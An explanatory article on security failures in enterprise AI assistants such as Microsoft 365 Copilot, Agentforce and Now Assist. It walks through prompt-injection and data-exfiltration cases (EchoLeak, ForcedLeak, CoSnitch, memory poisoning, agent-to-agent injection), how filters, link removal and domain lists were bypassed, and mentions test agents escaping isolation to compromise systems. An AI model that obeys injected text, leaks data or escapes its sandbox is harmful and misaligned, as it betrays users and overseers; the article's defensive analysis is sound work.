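# Security failures in enterprise AI assistants, and what they share with open-source agents

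## What enterprise assistants can read and do, and on whose authority

An enterprise assistant is an AI product that a company deploys with access to company data, such as mail, files, calendars and customer records. "Copilot" is a common product name for these assistants. A large language model writes the answers, and software around the model searches the company's data. In many products, that software can also send messages or change records. A program is an agent when its language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results, and many assistants now work this way for at least some tasks.

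Security researchers have repeatedly made enterprise assistants disclose data to people with no right to it, and some assistants have exposed data or damaged systems with no attacker involved. The severity of these failures depends largely on what the assistant can access and whose permissions it uses, both of which a company can find out before anything goes wrong.

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions inside Word, PowerPoint and Microsoft's other office applications. Employees use Copilot Studio, Microsoft's low-code tool, to build their own agents and share them with colleagues. Microsoft calls the person who builds an agent a maker. Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for agents that work on customer records. Some of these agents serve a company's staff, and others serve its customers. ServiceNow makes software that companies use to handle internal requests such as IT tickets, and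 its agents are called Now Assist. Google's Gemini for business includes Gemini in Workspace, which works across Gmail, Drive, Calendar and Chat, and Gemini Enterprise, which companies can connect to other sources such as BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

The code of an open-source agent such as OpenClaw is public, and the person who uses the agent usually also installs, configures and updates it. That person therefore decides which accounts it may access and which add-ons it loads. With an enterprise product, the vendor, an administrator and often a maker share those decisions.

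### The path of one request

Suppose a purchasing manager types "summarise this week's supplier emails" into Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Microsoft, Copilot first queries Microsoft Graph, the interface to the organisation's mail, chats and documents, and adds what it finds to the question. It then sends the enlarged prompt to the model and returns the model's response to the application. Microsoft calls the search step "grounding", though the general term is "retrieval". Google's equivalent is Workspace Intelligence, which finds and ranks content from the user's Workspace applications and passes it to Gemini.

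Retrieval selects content that is relevant to the question and that the searching account has permission to open. Neither test checks whether the content's author is trustworthy. A message from a stranger that mentions an invoice can pass both, so anyone who can email the manager has some chance of placing text in the model's input.

That input, the next stage, holds the vendor's standing instructions, the manager's question and the retrieved emails. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, identifies a basic weakness here: the model processes trusted and untrusted parts together, as a single stream of tokens (the fragments of text on which a model operates).

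If the user wants only a summary, the model may now write it. An agent also chooses tools. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing as a model calling tools repeatedly in a loop on a user's behalf. In its example, which is close to the manager's request, the user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. That one request leads to separate calls for searching, reading and writing. Salesforce's *Get Started with Agentforce for Employees* explains that a "reasoning engine" in Agentforce first picks a topic, meaning a job to do, and then the actions that belong to it. Because the result of a call normally goes back into the model's input before the next choice, outside text can enter several times during one request.

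Then the application displays the answer, which can contain links and images. To show an image, the reader's software contacts the server that hosts it. Display is therefore a possible exit channel, a route by which the assistant's output can reach an outside server or person.

The last step is any action the assistant takes, such as replying to a supplier or changing a record, and vendors check these actions in different ways. ServiceNow lets a company run a tool in "supervised" mode, in which a human must approve the tool's action first. Google says that Gemini looks for malicious content and suspicious activity before it performs an action, and blocks the action or leaves out the content if it finds any. According to Salesforce's *Give Users Access to Create and Update Records with Agentforce Coworker*, that agent changes records with the current user's permissions but does not check them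 until the user confirms the change. A user can therefore confirm a change that the platform then refuses, which is awkward but safe, provided the check runs before the record changes.

### Delegated access and service identity

Under delegated access, an assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot acts with the permissions of the user who is asking. According to Microsoft, if a purchasing manager cannot open the payroll folder, no question she asks will bring a payroll file into the model's input. Google makes the same commitment for Gemini in Workspace. Salesforce's employee agents run under the login of the person they help, so a manager and a member of her team who use the same agent each see only what their own role permits.

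The guarantee depends on the permissions being set correctly. If a colleague once shared the payroll folder with the whole company, the manager could already open it, perhaps without knowing, and Copilot's search can find it for her. In documentation from 2024, Microsoft said that users need "at least view permissions" for the content Copilot shows them, and told customers to make sure that the right groups have access to the right content.

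A service identity is an account that belongs to the assistant itself, and its permissions can exceed those of the user asking. GBDEV2210 (2025), a developer posting on Microsoft's community forum, described an example in *Copilot Agent with Salesforce*. The developer had built a Copilot Studio agent and connected it to Salesforce through a service account with administrator rights. Every user of the agent could then retrieve all the Salesforce data behind it, whatever their own Salesforce permissions were. This did not depend on a bug, because Salesforce applied the permissions of the service account rather than those of the employee who typed the question. The example is one developer's report, and the data came from a sandbox (a test copy), so nobody is known to have suffered harm.

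Copilot Studio also lets an agent borrow a person's account. A maker can connect a tool with their own credentials, which the agent then uses for everyone. Microsoft (2026) warns that every user of such an agent inherits the maker's permissions, often because the maker chose this setup for convenience during testing and then published the agent unchanged. The same post describes a help-desk agent of a kind that Microsoft says is more common in real companies than readers might expect. Someone in the support team connects the agent to a company database through MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard through which agents call tools published by other parties), then switches off sign-in, assuming that only colleagues will use it. Anyone with the link can then query the database through the agent.

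It is unclear whose credentials Copilot Studio tools use by default. Microsoft's post says that tools use the end user's credentials by default and that a scan warns a maker who changes this, but it also says that certain tools default to maker authentication. In the administrator's settings, Microsoft lets makers use either kind of credentials unless an administrator removes one. A company that has changed nothing should probably assume that some of its agents run on their makers' accounts.

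ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* describes two settings for whose authority an agent runs under. With "dynamic user", the default, the agent runs as whoever invoked it. With "AI user", it runs as a dedicated account with fixed roles. In ServiceNow's example, a job that needs elevated privileges fails under the first setting and succeeds under the second, even when a user with lower privileges starts it. A separate access control list determines who may start the agent, but doesn't affect what the agent may do once it runs. ServiceNow also offers role masking, which narrows the roles an agent can use, but only for agents that run as a dynamic user, so the more powerful AI user account lacks that limit.

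Chains of agents can make this worse. When one ServiceNow agent calls another, the platform checks the second agent's access list against the identity the first one runs under. By default, that is the employee who started the chain. If the first agent runs as an AI user, the platform checks the AI user's roles instead, so a single agent running as an AI user early in the chain can let an employee use later agents that they could not have started directly.

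Salesforce runs Agentforce's employee agents as the logged-in user, but it runs customer-facing agents as an "agent user" with its own profile and role. Some such account is hard to avoid, since a website visitor has no Salesforce login for the agent to use. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* therefore tells administrators to separate public actions, such as answering a question about company policy, from private ones, such as changing account details, which should run only after the customer has proved who they are. Obsidian Security's *Securing Salesforce Agentforce* (2026) identifies the greatest risk as an agent with broad read access to sales records that takes questions from employees who can't open those records themselves. The warning is sound for agents that run under their own account, but the post treats all Agentforce agents that way, which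 Salesforce's documentation on employee agents contradicts.

Google's commitment for Workspace may not carry over to Gemini Enterprise either. According to a reply in the Google developer forum thread *BigQuery table in Gemini Enterprise is fully accessible despite no access permissions*, the product reads BigQuery through its own service account, so a user's narrower rights do not apply. A forum answer is weaker evidence than documentation, but this one describes the same mechanism that GBDEV2210 ran into.

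Companies accept service identities partly because unattended work needs them. If an administrator forbids maker credentials in Copilot Studio, every tool call requires a live user's sign-in, so agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, recommends "on-behalf-of" tokens, which pass the user's authority to the agent without exceeding it, but notes that they require extra infrastructure to manage, complicate workflows when the scope is narrow, and reduce the agent's autonomy.

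### Where the path goes wrong

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. In the manager's request, it enters in one of the retrieved emails and takes effect when the model processes the assembled input. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, attributes this to models being unable to take the source of tokens into account once they process them. Delegated access doesn't keep such text out, because the email is in the manager's own mailbox and she is allowed to read it.

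A program becomes a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its legitimate authority to do something they are not authorized to do themselves. The idea is decades older than language models. An injected email makes an assistant a confused deputy when the model chooses a tool. The sender cannot search the manager's files, but the assistant can, and it runs a search that serves the sender. An assistant that uses a service identity can become a confused deputy earlier in the process, during retrieval, without any injection. An employee asks an ordinary question, and retrieval runs under an account that can see more than the employee can. Moving the agent to delegated access fixes this second failure but only reduces the first, because the attacker can still use the assistant to reach whatever the victim can open.

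The flaw is hard to separate from the feature here. A company that sets up an AI user in ServiceNow wants a low-privileged employee's request to succeed without returning more than the task needs, but it cannot specify that limit through the identity setting.

Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and an exit channel in one system the lethal trifecta. It applies to the path as a whole. Private data and untrusted content both arrive at retrieval, often in the same search, so the supplier summary meets two of the conditions before the model writes anything. The third depends on what happens at display and action. Email is an obvious exit channel, and Microsoft notes in its 2026 post that in some Copilot Studio agents the model's orchestration chooses the recipient and content at runtime. Web search is a less obvious exit channel. Microsoft's 2024 documentation explained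 that Copilot could send Bing a short query drawn partly from the user's Microsoft 365 data. Google says that Gemini in Workspace consults Google's internal index of the web instead of fetching live pages.

Willison expects the same security problem in any system that meets all three conditions. They are a good test for data theft, but an injected instruction could also make an assistant delete or alter records, which does not require a way to send data out.

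### What the evidence can show

Many software flaws receive a CVE number, a public identifier that lets vendors, researchers and customers refer to the same flaw. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Labs reported in January 2025, is CVE-2025-32711. A CVSS score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how an attacker reaches it, whether the victim has to act, and how much the attacker can read or change. Neither the CVE number nor the score indicates whether anyone has used the flaw against a victim. If a customer connects an agent to an administrator account, the resulting risk normally gets no CVE number, because the product is working as designed.

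Most of what follows about these products rests on demonstrations, in which researchers attack a shipped product, usually with their own accounts and data, and show that it discloses something or acts wrongly. A good demonstration establishes that the attack worked on that version, but not how often it would succeed or whether criminals ever tried it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven "real-world" attacks, including one on Microsoft Copilot, but these were researchers' demonstrations on real products. An experiment on an agent built for the purpose is weaker evidence still. Goel gave a small agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools and ran four risk scenarios ten times each without defences. The agent behaved unsafely in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the scenario. None of the four scenarios tested the case in which an employee obtains data through the assistant's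 own account. The evidence for that case is Goel's reasoning, the vendors' documentation and reports from people like GBDEV2210.

When a vendor evaluates its own defences, it can test parts of the system that outsiders never see, but it also picks the attacks and decides which results to publish. A description of a defence without a success rate, such as Google's statement that Gemini checks for threats before acting, is not an evaluation.

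Threat reports describe what a security team sees across many customers. Microsoft's 2026 post, which is similar to a threat report, lists ten misconfigurations that its researchers observe in practice, from agents that don't require sign-in to agents whose owners have left the company. The list is decent evidence that these mistakes occur, but it doesn't include how many customers made each one or how many lost data as a result.

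Harm to a real organisation is the rarest kind and needs the most proof. There must be an identified victim and an account, from the victim or an investigator, of what it lost. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026 meets that standard. Agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, running with reduced safeguards, got past their isolation through shared infrastructure, and they compromised systems at both companies. These were test agents that no company had deployed as assistants, so the incident is evidence of what agents can do with the access they find, but it is little evidence of how often Copilot or Agentforce customers are harmed.

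## How text from outside becomes an instruction

A language model generates each new token based on all the text before it in its input, regardless of who wrote it. When a purchasing manager asks an assistant to summarize emails from suppliers, she mostly wants those emails to shape the output. But they can also change what the model does next.

The software around the model marks where each part of the input begins, such as the user's turn or a retrieved document. These markers are tokens, like the rest of the input. In training, the model learns to give more weight to instructions that follow some markers than to text that follows others. But it doesn't always do this, and nothing in its computation stops it from treating a sentence in an email as a command.

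Microsoft classifies two of the flaws below, ShareLeak and CoSnitch, as "command injection", a category much older than language models. In the classic case, a visitor types characters into a web form and the database behind it runs them as part of a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no separate channel for outside text. Programmers also can't strip out dangerous characters, because an injected instruction consists of ordinary words.

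Even a careful human reader could not always tell from the wording alone whether a sentence is information or an instruction to follow. Suppose a supplier emails a manager, "Please send us the signed order." If the manager asked her assistant for a summary, it should report the request. If she asked it to deal with her suppliers' requests, it should act on it. An assistant that ignored every instruction in an email could not do the second task, so it has to judge what the user meant, and an attacker can try to influence that judgement.

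### What vendors add

Vendors use several defences against this weakness. One is a classifier, a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks text for signs of injection and blocks anything that looks suspicious. Microsoft lists this for Microsoft 365 Copilot as "prompt filtering", aimed at known injection patterns. It also lists "content separation", which distinguishes the user's instructions from outside content. Vendors generally do this by wrapping or altering the outside text and telling the model to treat it as material to work on. Developers can also train the model on examples that contain planted instructions and reward it for continuing the user's task.

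Marking and training make the model more likely to ignore an injected instruction, but the outcome still depends on the model. A classifier can stop text before it reaches the model, but it also has to judge intent from words, and it has to let through ordinary business mail, which is full of requests.

### Workspace messages

An early case, from August 2024, involved Slack AI, an assistant in Salesforce's workplace messaging service, Slack. It answered questions using public channels and the private messages the user could open. In *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, the security firm PromptArmor described how someone with an ordinary account in the same workspace could misuse the assistant.

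In PromptArmor's scenario, the attacker controlled one post in a public channel, and the victim had stored an API key, which is a password for software, in a private channel. The assistant searched public channels even if the victim had not joined them. When the victim asked about the key, the search could also return the attacker's post, and the answer then contained a link with the key hidden in its address. As Willison (2024) pointed out, the key reached the attacker's server only if the victim clicked the link. Delegated access did not prevent this, because the victim was entitled to see the key.

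Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published its findings. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* described the flaw as a way for an insider to show colleagues phishing links, while Dark Reading's *Slack Patches AI Bug That Let Attackers Steal Data From Private Channels* gave equal emphasis to data theft. Both attacks were possible because the attacker could choose a link that appeared in the assistant's answer.

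### Public forms

The Slack attacker needed an account in the company's workspace, but anyone on the internet can fill in a Salesforce Web-to-Lead form. This feature turns an enquiry from a company's website into a lead, which is a record of a possible customer.

Noma Security reported an attack on this feature to Salesforce in July 2025 and named it ForcedLeak. The outsider controlled only the text of a single lead. After the form was submitted, that text sat in the customer database with no effect until an employee asked Agentforce about the lead. The agent then read the text while it had access to the other leads. According to Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, the injected text instructed the agent to collect the leads' email addresses and put them into an image URL. The employee's browser would then request the image from a server the attacker chose. The Hacker News (2025) gave the flaw a CVSS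 score of 9.4.

Salesforce already had a rule restricting where its interface could load images from. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that Salesforce's fixes included taking back an expired domain, so the rule apparently still trusted that domain after its registration lapsed. Salesforce told Hackread that its patches stop Agentforce agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses. These measures block one way for data to leave, but a stranger's text in a lead still reaches the model in the same sequence as the employee's question.

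In April 2026 another firm, Capsule Security, disclosed PipeLeak, which also began with a public lead form in Agentforce. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* describes how the agent this time returned lead data by email. A list of trusted web addresses would probably not have helped, since the data no longer left through a web address. Claw Times, relaying a report by VentureBeat, quotes Salesforce as having "remediated the specific scenario described", a statement that doesn't extend to other forms or other ways of getting data out. Salesforce also made human confirmation the default for agents' email actions.

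Capsule disclosed ShareLeak in the same week. The flaw affected Copilot Studio agents that handle submissions to a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents inside a company. An outsider controlled what went into a form field, and the agent could access customer data and send email. In Capsule's demonstration, the agent sent the data to an address the attacker controlled. Microsoft assigned the flaw CVE-2026-21520 and a CVSS score of 7.5. In MITRE's public record, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft rates the attack as needing no login and no action from a victim. Two days after publication, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added an assessment that listed no known exploitation.

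Reports disagree about whether Microsoft's January 2026 patch worked. Claw Times says that it did not fully prevent data from leaving. An account on longform.social says that Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged suspicious behaviour but the data still left, and that Microsoft patched the flaw after Capsule reported it. Neither account makes clear whether Capsule saw this before the patch, in which case it would not be evidence that the patch failed. Either way, the mechanisms detected the attack without preventing the customer's data from being lost, though a warning logged afterwards may help an investigator.

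### Link parameters

Many assistants accept a question inside a web address, so a link can open the assistant with the question already typed. This makes prompts easy to share, but it also lets whoever writes the link choose the question.

Here the application presents an outsider's text as the user's own words, whereas in the other failures the model mistakes a document for a request. Even a model that perfectly distinguished users from documents would therefore follow the text. The application should provide the defence, and can do so by filling in the text and waiting for the user to press Enter.

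*Reprompt* (2026), by the data-security firm Varonis, demonstrates an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. When a victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link, Copilot ran the attacker's prompt in the victim's logged-in session without waiting for the victim to submit it. Copilot could access the victim's name, location and past conversations, and it could also fetch web pages. It would request a page from the attacker's server with some of this information in the address, and the server's reply would contain the next instruction. Because later instructions came from the server, the original link revealed little about what the attacker eventually asked for. Closing the chat window did not stop the exchange.

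Copilot had a safeguard against such leaks. In one test, Varonis tried to send out a made-up secret phrase, and Copilot removed it from the first web request but left it in the second. The test is strong evidence of a gap in enforcement. Varonis concluded that the safeguard checked only the first request, and guessed that Microsoft had limited it for speed. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration* reports that Microsoft confirmed it had patched the problem as of 14 January 2026. Varonis stated that Reprompt did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, but its *SearchLeak* (2026) later described an attack through a link parameter on that product too.

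Varonis reported in *CoSnitch* (August 2026) that the ordinary link parameter now only filled in the question, but a second, undocumented parameter made the question run immediately. The researchers kept asking Copilot why a link could not run a prompt automatically, and one of its refusals described the second parameter and the protections that supposedly disabled it. Models often invent details about their own workings, so this was weak evidence until the researchers built the link and the prompt ran.

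The outsider again controlled the opening prompt, but the assistant could now reach earlier chats and whatever the victim had connected to it, which might include Gmail, Google Drive, a calendar and OneDrive. Varonis recorded a run in which Copilot took the sender's address from an email in a connected Gmail account and sent it to an outside server. It also showed Copilot retrieving an email that contained a password in plain text, and explained how the same web request could send the password out. The examples about board meetings and financial files illustrate what an attacker could ask for, and are weaker evidence than the recorded run.

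Microsoft registered CoSnitch as CVE-2026-24301, with a CVSS score of 8.8. Microsoft says in its advisory that it has fully mitigated the flaw, that customers don't need to do anything, and that there is no known exploitation. Varonis has seen none either. Microsoft credits two people besides the Varonis researcher, one of them at Microsoft, so more than one team may have known about the flaw.

The evidence suggests that CoSnitch affected only the consumer version of Copilot, though press accounts have been unclear about this. Varonis names Copilot Personal and used that product's web address in its demonstration. Microsoft lists only "Copilot Web" as affected, and United Nations University also treats CoSnitch as a flaw in the consumer version. *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, names Microsoft 365 Copilot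 as well, but the OECD labels that text as AI-generated, and neither Varonis nor Microsoft supports the claim. Varonis said the business product was safe from Reprompt but does not explicitly say the same for CoSnitch. It also writes that the attack takes data "from enterprises", which can still happen if an employee connects a work account to a personal Copilot. The company's data is then accessible through an assistant that its administrators may not manage.

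### Stored memory

An injection normally lasts as long as the conversation that contains it. Many assistants now keep a memory, a set of saved facts and preferences that the software adds to the input of later conversations. If an outsider can get an instruction saved to the memory, it enters each later conversation, even after the page or email that carried it is gone.

The third CoSnitch flaw worked this way and did not need the special link. The outsider hid instructions in the code of a web page they controlled. When the victim asked Copilot to summarise the page, Copilot read the hidden text along with the visible article, and the model called the tool that saves memories. The victim saw a normal summary. In another example, Varonis had Copilot tell the user that a known software flaw posed no risk.

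Varonis showed that an outsider could change what Copilot tells the user later, but it did not show data leaving through the memory itself. An outsider could in principle store an instruction to send out data in a future session, and Varonis lists this among the possible effects. The change lasts until the user finds the entry in the settings and deletes it, although Varonis describes it as permanent. Changing a password or logging out does not remove the entry, and a company's security team would be unlikely to look there first.

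There is evidence that people have tried this outside research labs. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts meant to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in fields including finance, health and legal services. The companies hid them behind buttons that offered to summarise a page, and used publicly available tools to generate the links. Microsoft says all were legitimate businesses promoting themselves, and one was a security vendor.

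Microsoft counted the links that attempted to change an assistant's memory, but not how many succeeded. It says their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot. Still, the finding shows that memory injection is being attempted outside demonstrations. This matters for enterprise products because Microsoft 365 Copilot also has saved memories. If an injected memory made the assistant favour one supplier, a purchasing manager would have no obvious way to notice.

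### Records passed between agents

In ServiceNow's Now Assist, the injected text came from inside the company and moved from a weaker agent to a stronger one. AppOmni, a firm that secures business software, published the finding in November 2025. Its researcher Aaron Costello calls the attack "second-order" prompt injection because the attacker plants text in a record and waits for a more privileged person's agent to read it.

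Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One could read and categorise support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. He then created a low-privileged user who could open tickets but not read other people's. As that user, he opened a new ticket and put an instruction in its description.

When the administrator asked the first agent to categorise the ticket, the agent read the instruction. It had no tool for changing records, but Now Assist lets agents find one another and hand over work, so the platform passed the task to the second agent. That agent copied the contents of a ticket the attacker could not open into the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker read them. In further tests, Costello got agents to grant a user the administrator role and, where the system could send mail, to email out data from other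 records.

By default, ServiceNow agents run with the permissions of whoever invoked them, which normally limits what an employee can get. In this attack, an administrator invoked the agent, so a low-privileged attacker could use the administrator's permissions by leaving text where the agent would find it. The first version of the attack needed no outside server, because the data went into a ServiceNow ticket that the attacker was allowed to read. A control that watches only for traffic leaving the company would have missed it.

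Three defaults let the agents cooperate: the available language models supported agent discovery, agents published to the same channel joined the same team, and publishing an agent made it discoverable. Costello's attack also required tools that ran without human approval. ServiceNow told him the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. He did not really dispute this, telling The Hacker News (2025) that "it isn't a bug in the AI". AppOmni has a reason to stress the danger because it sells a monitoring product built to catch such attacks, but the test is specific enough for a ServiceNow customer to check.

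ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was switched on during all of this testing.

### How much a filter can stop

Costello's result was not an isolated case. EchoLeak also began by getting past Microsoft's injection classifier, as Willison noted. These cases don't show that filters are worthless, because researchers rarely publish the attempts that a filter blocked. But they do raise the question of how good a filter would have to be.

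Suppose a filter catches 99% of injection attempts, and suppose that each attempt has the same 1% chance of getting through whatever happened to the others. The chance that the filter blocks all of 500 attempts is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 0.7%. The chance of at least one miss is therefore

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993,

or about 99%. An attacker reaches even odds after only 69 attempts. Cutting the miss rate to 0.1% lowers the figure for 500 attempts to about 39%, which is a real improvement, but roughly 4,600 attempts bring it back to 99%. Sending a few thousand emails or form submissions costs very little.

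The calculation depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If an attacker sends 500 identical messages to a filter that always gives the same answer to the same text, the filter blocks all of them or none, so the calculation overstates the danger. An attacker who adapts has a better chance than the calculation gives, because they can use each blocked message to work out what to change, and the chance of success rises from one attempt to the next.

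An attacker may not need to test messages on the victim. Anyone who can get an account on the same product can test them there, against much the same filter, and send the victim only the one that worked. The victim's security team then sees a single message, with no earlier failures to alert it. Even if the filter misses the message, the attacker can steal data only if the model follows the instruction and the assistant has access to data and a way to send it out.

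In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to talk a model out of its own rules. The defences included classifiers, ways of marking untrusted text and specially trained models, which covers all the approaches that vendors describe. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were close to zero. When the researchers tailored their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human testers, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

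Some of those attacks relied on more knowledge of the defence, or more attempts, than an outsider would have against a commercial product, and the twelve defences were not complete products with several layers. The 90% figure therefore does not estimate how often an attack on Copilot or Agentforce would succeed. The study is more useful for interpreting a vendor's test results, because a filter's low miss rate on a fixed collection of known attacks is weak evidence of how well it would stop an attacker who has studied it.

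A patch can have the same limit. Researchers whose account appears on the Cloud Security Alliance site had made an agent built in Copilot Studio leak data, and Microsoft issued a fix. When the researchers tested the fix, their original messages no longer worked, and they concluded that Microsoft had mainly added a classifier that recognised those messages. This is an inference, because Microsoft had not given them the details. If they are right, the fix protects customers against copies of the published attack but much less against rewritten versions.

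Copied attacks are common enough to be worth stopping. The promotional links that Microsoft found came from ready-made tools, and their wording was so similar that its researchers could give customers a short list of keywords to search for. A filter should work well against such attacks. But an attacker who wants one particular company's customer records has good reason to write something new, which a filter may miss.

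## How data leaves Microsoft 365 Copilot

When an injected instruction gets past the filter, the attacker still needs a way to receive the data. Copilot may find a password in the victim's mailbox and include it in its answer, but the attacker can't see the victim's screen. The agents in PipeLeak and ShareLeak could email the data out, but Microsoft 365 Copilot could not send email on its own, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the attack of that name. Researchers therefore looked for other ways to get the data out, and the first ones they found relied on how software displays an answer.

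### How displaying an answer can send data

To show an image, a browser sends the image's full address to the server that hosts it, and the server normally logs the request. The part of the address after the server's name can be almost any text. If that text is a password, the server's owner can read it in the log, even if no image exists at that address.

Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text and adding links and images. As in ForcedLeak, an attacker can inject an instruction to include an image whose address points to the attacker's server and ends with data from the victim's files, and the victim sees at most a broken image.

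A link can carry data in the same way once the victim clicks it, as in the Slack AI attack. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 leak of this kind from Microsoft 365 Copilot. A phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and put what it found into a link, using invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

The image version is older. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger recalls reporting it to Microsoft in 2023, when the product was still Bing Chat. He says Microsoft was the first vendor to fix it, followed by the makers of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Willison (2025) had seen variants in about a dozen products by June of that year.

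### Why a list of permitted domains is not enough

Microsoft placed several defences between the model's answer and an outside server. One of these, link removal, deletes external links and images from the answer before the user sees it. It has to recognise every way of writing a link, and there are many because browsers also accept HTML, the language of web pages.

Output sanitization makes the browser show any HTML in Copilot's answer as plain text instead of rendering it. This works only if sanitization finishes before the browser starts rendering the answer.

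The third defence is a Content Security Policy, a set of rules that a website sends to the browser with the page. It lists the domains from which the page may load images, with separate lists for fonts and other file types. The browser enforces the policy whatever the model writes, so it won't request an image from an attacker's domain that isn't on the list.

But the policy covers only requests that the browser makes. Some permitted domains run services that fetch other addresses on request, for example so that a chat program can preview a link or a search engine can analyse a picture. If Copilot's answer contains an image address that points to one of these services, with the attacker's address and the stolen text inside it, the browser sends the request because the service's domain is on the list. The service then contacts the attacker's server from Microsoft's network, where the browser's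 policy has no effect. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery, and they have known about it in ordinary websites for more than a decade.

A domain list therefore stops such a leak only if no service on it will forward a request to an address an outsider chose. That is hard to check on a long list. The image list that Aim Labs published in its report on EchoLeak had more than two dozen distinct entries, and several covered every subdomain of a large service such as Bing, SharePoint or Teams.

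### Four disclosures in one product

Between June 2025 and December 2026, researchers published four sets of attacks that took data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The last, ReLeak, covered three separate flaws.

| Disclosure | What the victim did | Defence that failed | Exit channel | Fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | Link removal, then the domain list | Image fetched through Teams | May 2025 |
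| Copirate 365 (CVE-2026-24299) | Used Copilot on a shared document | HTML cleaning, then the font list | Font requested from an outside server | March 2026 |
| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | Clicked a Microsoft link | Output cleaning, then the domain list | Image fetched through Bing | By June 2026 |
| ReLeak (CVE-2026-124115) | Made an ordinary request | Apparently the domain list | Image fetched through Bing | November 2026 |
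| ReLeak (CVE-2026-124132) | Made an ordinary request | Display defences did not apply | Generated document opened by a background service | November 2026 |
| ReLeak (CVE-2026-78501) | Made an ordinary request | Network isolation of the code sandbox | Code that Copilot ran | September 2026 |

Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026) lists three more disclosure flaws that Microsoft announced on a single day in May 2026. Some of them are in the Edge browser's version of Copilot Chat.

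### EchoLeak

The attacker sent an email, and the victim only had to ask Copilot a question that made its search return that email. Aim Labs wrote the email to match many kinds of question so that Copilot would be more likely to retrieve it. The attacker did not need to know what the company stored, because the email contained instructions for the model to pick out the most sensitive item in its input.

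After the email passed the injection classifier, Aim Labs still had to get around Copilot's link removal. Copilot deleted external links written in the usual Markdown form, but it did not recognise Markdown's alternative form, which puts the link's address elsewhere in the text. Images could use the same form, so Aim Labs replaced the link with an image and no longer needed the victim to click.

The browser then blocked the image because the attacker's server was not on the list of permitted domains. Aim Labs searched those domains for a service that would fetch the image instead. A SharePoint function would do so only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service did not require an invitation, and the attack worked when Aim Labs used it.

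The email also told Copilot not to cite it as a source, so the answer contained no sign of where the instruction came from, and the victim had little chance of noticing the attack. Aim Labs wrote that, to its knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install and no direct way to see what had changed. Reddy and Gujral, working second-hand from public reports, mention two changes. Copilot now strips embedded images and the alternative form of link from incoming outside content, and the patches reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's input in some contexts. If their account is right, the first change covered a link notation that had been missed, while the second could keep the attacker's text from reaching the model, at least for companies that use the options. It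 is unclear whether Microsoft also changed the Teams service.

The 2024 attacks that leaked data from Copilot and Slack AI needed a click, but EchoLeak did not. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection that took data from an AI product in real use, which is too broad because the 2024 leaks came earlier.

### Copirate 365

Around September or October 2025, Rehberger noticed that Copilot could now display small web pages inside the chat. He reported an attack on this feature to Microsoft in October and later presented it under the name Copirate 365.

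In Rehberger's demonstration, the victim opened a Word document that someone else had shared and typed a greeting to Copilot. Copilot read the document, followed the instructions hidden in it and searched the victim's mailbox for a particular email. It then built a small web page. To display the page, the software requested a font from Rehberger's server, using an address that contained the text of the email. Rehberger showed the attack in desktop Word and in the online versions of Word and Excel.

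Microsoft had anticipated part of this and removed image tags, the usual HTML for placing a picture on a page, from the preview. But a page's style rules can also request files. Rehberger first used them to request a background image, which the policy's image list restricted. The font list was looser and let him send a request directly to his own server, without a Microsoft service to forward it.

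The attack also had to get past Copilot's default view, which showed the page's code and loaded nothing until the user switched to the preview. Copilot followed an instruction in the injected text to open the preview, which shows that a step left to the user is a safeguard only if the model can't perform it for them.

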